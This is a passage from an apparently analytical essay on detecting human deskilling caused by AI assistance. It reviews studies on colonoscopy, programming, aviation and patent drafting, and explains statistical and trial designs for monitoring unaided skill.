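van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, accept the fall but interpret it differently. They call it "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise spotting growths less and turn their attention to other parts of the examination. In their view this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when AI is absent or wrong. In the reply printed after the letter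 by van de Sande and colleagues, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their own study as hypothesis-generating and call for trials to determine whether the effect is genuine.

### No decline in Japan or Norway

A study from a single Japanese center points the other way. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) covers colonoscopies performed there from January 2021 to December 2023. The center installed AI in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. The researchers then used *propensity score matching*, which pairs patients who were equally likely to be examined with AI based on their recorded characteristics, leaving 2,356 patients in each group.

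Okumura and colleagues tracked adenoma detection in procedures with and without AI. They kept a running total of how far results were above or below a target, so a lasting change in detection appears as a change in the total's slope. They found no decline in detection in procedures without AI. Doctors who had detected adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the tool arrived improved even in rooms without it, and the other doctors showed no significant change.

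The same doctors worked in both rooms, so the room measures access to AI during a procedure, not past exposure to it. Comparing the rooms therefore cannot show what AI did to the doctors. The evidence on skill comes from the trend over time, but doctors may improve over three years for other reasons. A 3-point gain from experience would hide a 3-point loss from AI. Pedersen and colleagues raise this objection, which applies less to the Polish study because it covered only six months. An editorial on the Japanese study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the study's findings robust but notes that some of the researchers had helped develop the AI system and that the study left out beginners.

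Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that doctors had found more large adenomas and cancers without AI. They suggested that AI draws doctors' attention to trivial growths. The Okumura group answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small, with 31 cancers found without AI and 16 with it. The cancers averaged 20.6 mm, large enough that AI should hardly affect whether doctors find them, so the group attributed the gap to unmeasured differences between the patients. But if matching failed to balance the patients for cancer, it may also have failed to balance them for adenomas.

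Pedersen and colleagues come closer to testing for a lasting loss, because their 13 doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before AI and 27.2% after its removal (odds ratio 0.93, 95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The confidence interval excludes a fall as large as the one in Poland, where the odds ratio was 0.69, but it doesn't exclude a smaller fall.

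Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but this is weak evidence of learning because their shares of the procedures changed. Three of them performed only 14, 17 and 25 procedures in the last phase, and their rates were below the group's average. If each doctor had performed the same share of procedures as in the first phase, the later rate would have been 30.1%. A model that adjusts for who performed each procedure gives an odds ratio of 1.03, which is practically no change. Dropout causes the same distortion, although none of these doctors had dropped out.

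Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Norwegian and Polish results can be reconciled. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so their detection without it may have suffered only temporarily and would have recovered once they stopped using AI altogether. That would be a risk to patients but not internalized deskilling. The studies also used different tools and measures. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a Polish study of trainees, reports better later performance among those who trained with AI. It compared only six doctors, however, so individual talent could easily account for the difference.

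### Comparing people with themselves

One way to deal with differences in talent is to compare each person or center with its own past. In the Polish data, much of the variation among the eight rates comes from center 3, which found more adenomas than the others in both periods. If we subtract each center's average, the period explains 68% of the remaining variance, compared with 24% of the total variance before, and U drops from 0.76 to 0.32. The average fall per center is still 6.3 points.

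Panel models extend this idea to repeated measurements of several things at once. The most common one in psychology is the *cross-lagged panel model*, which predicts skill from earlier skill and earlier AI use:

skill now = a + β × earlier skill + γ × earlier AI use + other influences

A second equation predicts AI use in the same way, so the model allows for people who turn to AI because they are struggling. In a review of 270 articles that Usami cites, more than 90% of the models for such two-way relationships were of this type.

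Its weakness is that γ mixes differences between people with changes within a person, and these can even have opposite signs. In Usami's example, regular exercise lowers most people's risk of a heart attack, but a bout of intense exercise can cause one. Similarly, heavy AI users may be weaker programmers than light users even if no individual gets worse by using AI more.

The *random-intercept* version first splits each score into three parts:

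skill = group average at that time + person's stable level + temporary deviation

It does the same for AI use and then applies the lagged equations only to the deviations. The coefficient γ now describes whether people who use AI more than they usually do are later less skilled than they usually are. This removes differences between people that stay constant, such as talent and schooling.

The choice of model can change the conclusion. In *Student engagement and self-regulated learning across standard and AI-enhanced flipped learning*, the ordinary model found that students who took a more active part in class later regulated their learning better, but the random-intercept version did not confirm this. With only three waves of data, some quantities in the random-intercept version were also hard to estimate, so the disagreement does not settle the question. *AI literacy mediates AI assisted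 diagnosis participation and critical thinking* used the ordinary model to follow 372 medical students over three waves. Their critical thinking was very stable between waves, with coefficients of 0.71 and 0.74. Lasting differences between students would produce such stability, and the ordinary model does not separate those differences from changes within each student.

Random-intercept models do not remove confounders that change over time, such as a workload that rises just as someone starts using AI. They also assume that people's stable levels are unrelated to their deviations from those levels, an assumption Usami identifies as the distinctive feature of this model. It fails if, for example, the best programmers pull further ahead every year.

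The model has two other limits that matter especially for AI. The group average absorbs any loss that everyone shares, so the model, like U, cannot detect a decline that affects a whole profession equally. Someone who used AI heavily before the first wave and continues to do so has no deviation in AI use, so the model treats any loss of skill that has already happened as part of their stable level, as if they had never had the skill.

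### When lost practice is part of the harm

Analysts who worry about confounding tend to adjust for everything they have measured. This backfires when they adjust for something that AI use itself has changed:

AI use → less practice → lower skill

AI use → lower skill by other routes

Suppose AI causes heavy users to find 3 fewer faults, 2 because they no longer practise and 1 for other reasons, such as learning to trust AI too much. Comparing heavy and light users with the same amount of practice shows a gap of only 1 fault. If half the group are heavy users and scores otherwise have a standard deviation of 4, U is 0.88 for a gap of 3 faults and 0.98 for a gap of 1. Adjusting for practice therefore leaves out two-thirds of the harm, even though lost practice may be the main way AI erodes skill.

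*Temporal effects of maternal psychological distress on child mental health problems* describes this error and a second one in research on families. Here, the second error can arise from unmeasured causes of practice, such as motivation. Motivated people practise more and also learn more from other sources. A heavy AI user who still practises as much as a light user is probably unusually motivated, and therefore scores better than heavy users in general would with that much practice. Comparing people with equal practice can make AI look even less harmful than its direct effect alone would.

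It is often unclear which variables are consequences of AI use. *Association between generative AI dependence and medical students' clinical reasoning* reports that more dependent students scored lower on a measure of clinical reasoning, with a standardized coefficient of −0.320. The coefficient shrinks to −0.171 when the analysis also includes critical thinking. If AI dependence weakens critical thinking, the smaller coefficient leaves out almost half of the association that should be counted. If weak critical thinkers become dependent on AI, as *Differentiation under pressure* proposes, the larger coefficient includes confounding. The medical student study measured everything at about the same time, so its data cannot show whether dependence or weak critical thinking came first.

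Practice can also play both roles:

early AI use → less practice → more AI use later

less practice → lower skill

The feedback loop described earlier, in which a programmer hands over more and more debugging, has this form. Analysts who ignore practice will blame later AI use for a loss that poor practice caused, but adjusting for practice in the usual way hides the harm that early AI use did. *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures* describes the same problem in medicine. Doctors may interrupt HIV treatment when they see symptoms of pneumonia, and those symptoms also predict how the patient will fare.

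*Marginal structural models* avoid this problem by weighting people instead of comparing those with equal practice. *Childhood stunting and subsequent educational outcomes* explains the two steps. Researchers first estimate how likely each person was, at each time, to have the exposure they actually had, given their history. They then give more weight to people whose exposure was unlikely, and relate the outcome to exposure alone.

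The company with busy reviewers illustrates this weighting at a single point in time. A busy reviewer had an 80% chance of using AI, so each busy user gets a weight of 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 and each busy non-user gets 1 / 0.2 = 5. The 80 busy users and the 20 busy non-users then each count as 100 people. For less busy reviewers the weights are reversed, with 5 for users and 1.25 for non-users. After weighting, users and non-users have the same workload, and their averages are 11 and 12 faults, which differ by the true loss of 1 fault. U calculated with these weights is 0.97 instead of 0.69. With repeated measurements, researchers calculate weights at every wave and multiply each person's weights together.

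The method depends on four assumptions. Researchers must have measured every important confounder, so an unrecorded difference in motivation can still bias the result. Their model of who uses AI must be correct. "AI use" must also mean one definite thing, which is doubtful when assistants change every few months and people use them in different ways. Finally, everyone must have had some chance of using AI and some chance of not using it. If 99 of the 100 busy reviewers use AI, the one who doesn't gets a weight of 100 and represents the whole group. If all 100 use it, the data contain no busy non-users to weight.

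## Measurements that could detect the loss, and what the share adds

Four invented populations illustrate what a monitoring program needs besides current scores and records of AI use. In each, people take a test without AI, and a reviewer needs 80 points to count as competent. Among people with the same AI use, scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15.

| Population | Who uses AI | Mean score now | U | Below 80 points |
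|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loss | Everyone | 100 | 1 | 9% |
| Shared loss of 10 points | Everyone | 90 | 1 | 25% |
| Users lost 10 points | Half | 95 (users 90, others 100) | 0.90 | 17% |
| No loss, but weaker people chose AI | Half | 100 (users 95, others 105) | 0.90 | 10% |

If everyone uses AI, U is 1 whether or not there has been a loss of judgment. If half the people use it, and users score 10 points lower on average than non-users, the gap creates a variance of 25 between the groups. With a variance of 225 within the groups, U is 225/250 = 0.90, whether or not AI caused the gap.

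If everyone uses AI, comparing the current mean with the mean from before AI arrived reveals the loss. The mean was 100 in both of these populations and has dropped to 90 in only one. If half the people use AI, detecting a loss requires the earlier scores of the people who later started using it. They have lost 10 points if they used to average 100, like everyone else, but nothing if they already averaged 95.

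Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, knows of no system that measures, across a whole population, how sustained AI use changes what learners can do unaided, though most of the parts for one exist.

### Tests that already exclude automation

Aviation is the closest precedent. *Flightpath Management* (2022), guidance from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, recommends hand-flying practices to airlines and charter operators. In a safety alert (2022), the FAA asks them to include manual flying in company policy and training and to reinforce it in proficiency checks. AVweb's *FAA Wants GA Hand Flying Skills Checked* reports that the FAA has directed instructors to emphasize hand flying in private pilots' periodic reviews. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, also wants pilots to maintain these skills, but its recommendations are not mandatory.

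These checks compare each pilot with a standard, not with pilots who have never used an autopilot, so unlike U, they still work when every pilot uses automation. But they do not measure how much skill pilots have lost because of automation, since a pilot may fly badly for other reasons.

An FAA working group cites a NASA study concluding that thinking skills, such as navigating and recognizing failures, erode quickly without practice. A check for people who oversee AI should therefore test whether they notice a problem, as well as whether they can do the work once someone points it out.

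Some programming contests also exclude AI. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users from 2018 to 2025 on Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete without supervision. Some of them also appeared on the rosters of two international contests that ban AI and supervise contestants in person. Yao could not observe AI use directly and instead looked for traces it would leave, such as more problems solved at the first attempt and fewer quick debugging retries.

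Among users outside the two contests, those who showed more of this pattern improved less after ChatGPT's release. A difference of one standard deviation was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, which is roughly 6% of the average gain. Among users on the contest rosters, the association was weaker and not statistically significant. Yao attributes this to the qualifying rounds, which also ban AI and so keep out people who let AI do their practice for them. An employer that tested only people who had passed a demanding entrance exam could miss a loss for the same reason, so a monitoring program should test a random sample of the whole profession.

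Medicine seems to be at an earlier stage. *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that hospitals are adopting safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgment. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), Eric Poon of Duke Health is still asking which skills doctors need to retain.

The surgeon Nabil Chehade, also quoted by Tanner, used to worry that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. According to Chehade, 15 to 20 years later surgeons can treat many of those complications without opening the abdomen. A test of open surgery would have detected a real loss of skill, but the loss mattered less over time. A testing program therefore has to include regular reviews of which skills oversight still requires.

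### The test, the standard and the baseline

A program to detect AI-driven loss of judgment would begin with a supervised test taken without AI, built around secret anchor items to detect changes in difficulty. The main burden is time. A two-hour test for 1,000 radiologists takes 2,000 hours, or about one radiologist's working year, not counting the time needed to write and score it.

Existing records are a poor substitute. Fan examined data on 181 university students who scored much higher on assignments, for which they could use AI, than on supervised exams. But the assignments and exams also differed in format, timing and stakes, so Fan could not attribute the gap to AI. Comparing assisted performance with unaided skill requires equivalent tasks for both. Fan also recommends including unfamiliar problems, which people cannot solve by remembering an earlier answer.

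Next, the program needs a fixed standard of competence. For the fault-finding test, experts might agree in advance that a reviewer must find at least 8 of the 20 faults. Grading on a curve instead would hide any loss that everyone shares. Codeforces ratings have this weakness because they measure skill relative to other users, so if every programmer on the site got worse by the same amount, their ratings could stay the same. The drawback of a fixed standard is that experts have to defend a somewhat arbitrary cutoff, and people just below it are hardly different from people just above it.

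The program should give the first test before people start using AI. This baseline distinguishes people who lost skill from people who started with less, as in the four populations. It also makes the later comparison more precise. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two equal groups at the usual 5% level,

people needed = 31.4 / d²

Detecting a difference of 0.2 requires about 800 people, and detecting a difference of 0.1 requires about 3,100. If baseline scores correlate at 0.7 with later scores, adjusting for them roughly halves these numbers. Fan recommends planning for differences this small, because everyday AI use varies more than use in a trial and records of it contain errors. The baseline's main drawback is that no one can collect it after AI use begins, though a hospital that installs an AI tool next month can still test its radiologists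 this month.

### Random and staggered access

A baseline shows that AI users have lost skill, but not that AI is the reason. To establish the cause, an employer can decide at random who gets AI and when. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, distinguish four effects that such a trial could measure. Suppose radiologists find these numbers of bleeds per 100 scans that contain one:

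| | With AI today | Without AI today |
|---|---|---|
| Never used AI before | 86 | 80 |
| Always used AI until now | 88 | 74 |

The *immediate effect* is what AI adds the first time someone uses it, 86 − 80 = +6. The *habituation effect* is what repeated use adds to assisted performance, 88 − 86 = +2. Their sum is the *global effect*, +8, which most trials try to measure. The *skilling effect* is the difference between people who have just lost AI and people who never had it, 74 − 80 = −6. A hospital that measured only the global effect would see an improvement and miss this loss.

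Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in people's behavior as they kept using the algorithm. In many trials, researchers decide separately for each case whether to show the algorithm's advice. Every participant then works both with and without the advice, as the doctors in the Japanese colonoscopy study did, so researchers have no straightforward way to estimate the skilling effect.

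Their alternative is the *stepped double wedge*, which divides people into four groups. The first always has AI, and the second never does. People in the third start using it at different times, while those in the fourth begin with AI and lose it at different times. In each period, researchers compare the people who have just lost AI with those who have not yet had it.

This design needs many people. Wang and Baiocchi give a formula for dividing them up that limits the worst-case error across all four effects. For 1,000 people and five periods, it assigns about 148 to never having AI, 124 to always having it, 424 to starting later and 304 to losing it. Only 88 people lose AI in the last period, when the effect of long use should be clearest. If each person contributes one score per period, the 95% confidence interval for the skilling effect in that period extends about 0.26 standard deviations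 either way.

A simpler trial would give AI to 500 people, withhold it from another 500 and test everyone without AI at the end. The interval would extend only about 0.12 standard deviations either way. If a program can run a separate test, the simpler trial measures the loss more precisely. The double wedge is more useful when researchers can observe only people's ordinary work, or when they also want to know how the benefit of AI changes with use.

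Colleagues influence one another, which is a reason to assign whole hospitals instead of individuals. The cost is again precision. If each hospital has m radiologists, and the correlation between the scores of colleagues is ρ,

effective number of people = actual number / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With 40 hospitals, 25 radiologists in each and a ρ of 0.05, the 1,000 radiologists provide only as much information as 455 unrelated ones.

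Staggered starts also help rule out other events as the cause of a decline. If two of the four Polish centers had introduced their colonoscopy tool a year later than the others, researchers could have checked whether detection also fell at centers without AI. But patients at those two centers would have had to wait for a tool that might have helped them, and any such trial has to justify that delay ethically.

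### Testing again after a delay

A retest some weeks later can rule out a brief disruption as the explanation for a low score. Fan describes a trial by Barcaui in which 120 students either used a chatbot freely or studied in the traditional way. On a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower. The students couldn't revise for a test they didn't expect, but professionals whose employer tests them every year may prepare.

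Long studies also lose participants. *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly gave some patent lawyers an AI drafting assistant for three months. Independent attorneys scored the work without knowing who had received the assistant. *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 133 lawyers at 11 US firms took part, but only 91 completed everything. The assistant raised draft quality by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90.

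On day 90, the lawyers also reviewed a patent without AI. A Korean summary of the trial, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), reports that senior lawyers who had been using AI scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than those who had not. Juniors, with less than seven years' experience, showed no average gain, but their scores were more spread out than the comparison group's, with more good and more poor results. Google paid for the experiment and supplied the tool.

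Only 24 juniors took this test, 17 with experience of the assistant and 7 without. The standard error of the difference between such small groups is about 0.45 standard deviations, so the trial could easily have missed a loss of half a standard deviation among juniors. To produce separate results for beginners, a program has to recruit enough of them at the start, allowing for dropout.

### When nearly everyone already uses AI

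In many professions it is too late to take a baseline measurement, and researchers may be unable to find a comparison group that has never used AI. If so, they have to compare something other than users and non-users.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* compares different kinds of problems. Its data come from ALEKS, a mathematics platform whose placement test more than 400 US colleges use. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot, but some ALEKS problems require the student to read and manipulate a graph on the screen. If AI replaces practice mainly on word problems, then

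effect of AI = change on word problems − change on graph problems

The study uses 6,698 supervised-test answers to questions that the software assigned at random rather than to suit the student. Over the 11 quarters after ChatGPT's release, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems (95% confidence interval 2% to 44%). For a problem that 60% of students used to solve, this would mean a drop to about 53%. College students' study time on word problems also fell by 27% relative to graph problems.

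Anything that affects both kinds of problem equally, such as a generally weaker group of students, cancels out. So does an equal loss of skill on both kinds, which means the method could understate the harm. A decline in reading would also look like an effect of AI, because word problems require more reading. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%, which the researchers regard as strong evidence that AI is responsible. The rise is good evidence that students used AI on those tests, but weaker readers could have used it too. The method also needs tasks that AI cannot easily do for people, and these are becoming harder to find.

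Another option is to compare institutions that adopted AI at different times. Suppose reviewers at one company find 14 faults on average before it adopts AI and 11 two years later. At a company that has not yet adopted it, the average falls from 13 to 12 over the same period. The estimated effect of AI is (11 − 14) − (12 − 13) = −2 faults. The subtraction removes any decline both companies share, but it assumes they would have declined equally without AI. With only two companies, a new manager at one could account for the whole difference, so a program needs many companies. The comparison ends when the last of them adopts AI.

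An employer can also randomize practice instead of access. It could ask a random half of its reviewers to work without AI one day a week, then test everyone unaided after six months. If those who practised find 2 more faults than the others, working without AI has preserved or restored at least that much skill. If they do no better, there may have been no loss, or one day a week may be too little to repair it. The drawback is slower work on those days.

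Outages occasionally provide tests that nobody has to arrange. Yao mentions a study of a call center where workers who had used an AI assistant still handled chats faster during outages than before they first had it. Outages test readiness realistically because nobody can prepare for them. But they are short, the workers had also gained experience in the meantime, and speed doesn't measure quality.

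### What the program should report

Suppose a company tests 1,000 programmers before any of them has AI, gives it to a random half and tests everyone again after two years. The standard is 8 faults out of 20. An invented report might look like this:

| Result | Programmers with AI | Programmers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mean faults found | 12, then 10 | 12, then 12 |
| Below the standard | 16%, then 31% | 16%, then 16% |
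| Variance of scores | 16, then 16 | 16, then 16 |
| Effect of having AI | −2 faults (95% interval −2.3 to −1.7) | |

The interval assumes that the correlation between a person's two scores is 0.8. U is 0.94, which someone could take as reassuring. The change in the mean is easier to understand, because 2 faults out of 20 means reviewers with AI experience miss 10 more of every 100 faults.

The fraction below the standard matters because almost nobody may be near the average. *The AI Skill Trap* (Cai, 2026) presents an economic model in which workers learn by doing tasks themselves and learn much more slowly when they delegate. Those who start above a certain skill level keep working and improving. Those who start below it rely on AI, and their skill declines until rebuilding it would take too much of their remaining career. The profession splits into experts and people who depend on AI.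 This split is a simulated result, but a program that published only means could not detect one like it.

Raw variances, reported separately for users and non-users, can reveal effects that cancel out in the mean. Suppose AI leads half of the junior programmers to find 3 more faults and the other half to find 3 fewer. The mean stays at 12 and U is 1, but the variance among users rises from 16 to 25, and the fraction below the standard rises from 16% to 22%. The patent lawyers' results suggest this possibility deserves attention.

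The report should also give the effect per unit of exposure. If the programmers with AI hand over half their reviews and the others none, the loss is 0.4 faults for each additional 10% of reviews handed over, assuming the loss is proportional to the share handed over. This figure helps a company judge how much delegation is safe. The number depends on the unit chosen, as it did in the puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues.

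Every figure, including U, needs a confidence interval. With 1,000 people and a U near 0.90, the standard error of U is about 0.018. The standard error of the change in U between two independent samples of that size is about 0.025, so U could move by almost 0.05 from one year to the next by chance.

### What the share is good for

U can show how closely current differences in skill track AI use in one defined population. In the company's report, AI use accounts for 6% of the variance in unaided fault-finding among these 1,000 programmers on this test. That is enough to reject a claim that most of the differences between them come from AI, but it is irrelevant to whether finding 2 fewer faults is acceptable.

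Variance shares can also help analysts notice unequal effects. Analysts can calculate how much more of the variance they explain when they let the effect of AI differ between novices and experts. In the earlier example with equal numbers of each, this raised AI's share from 0.11 to 0.22. An increase like that is a reason to estimate the effect separately for each group, ideally in a trial, because analysts cannot tell from the share which group is losing skill.

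Finally, AI use can help an employer decide whom to test. Suppose it can test only half of its staff. If it chooses them at random, it should expect to find half of those who score below 80 points. In the invented population whose users lost 10 points, testing only the users would find 73% of these low scorers. In the population where weaker people chose AI, it would find 77%, so AI use can help predict low scores even where it did no harm. If everyone uses AI and shares the loss, knowing who uses it does not help, and the employer should test everyone or a random sample.

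This use requires safeguards. Fan argues that a monitoring program for students should require consent, keep its data away from the people who grade or discipline them, and never base high-stakes decisions about individuals on how it classifies their AI use. Similar rules would make sense at work. Employees who thought they could lose their jobs for admitting to heavy AI use would have a reason to hide it, and the record of exposure would become less accurate.

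### When a change in the share can be interpreted

A change in U over time is evidence of a change in AI's effect on skill only under strict conditions:

- The program samples the same kind of people each time, and dropout does not distort the comparison.
- AI use is as common and as varied as before.
- The program defines exposure in the same way and records it equally accurately.
- The test measures the same skill with the same reliability.
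- Other influences on skill, such as training, produce as much variation as before.
- Random assignment has removed confounding, or the program has good evidence that confounding has not changed.
- The means show whether users score higher or lower than others, and the direction has not reversed.
- The change is larger than chance would explain.

Suppose U falls from 0.90 to 0.80 in a population where half the people use AI. If every condition holds and users scored 10 points lower than non-users at the start, they now score 15 points lower. But U also falls to 0.80 if the gap stays at 10 points and better training reduces the standard deviation within each group from 15 to 10. The raw variances distinguish these cases, because the variance between users and non-users rises from 25 to 56 in the first and stays at 25 in the second.

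Few professions are likely to meet the condition on adoption while AI use is still spreading. If one does, the program needs the means and variances to check the other conditions, and it can calculate the gap directly from them.
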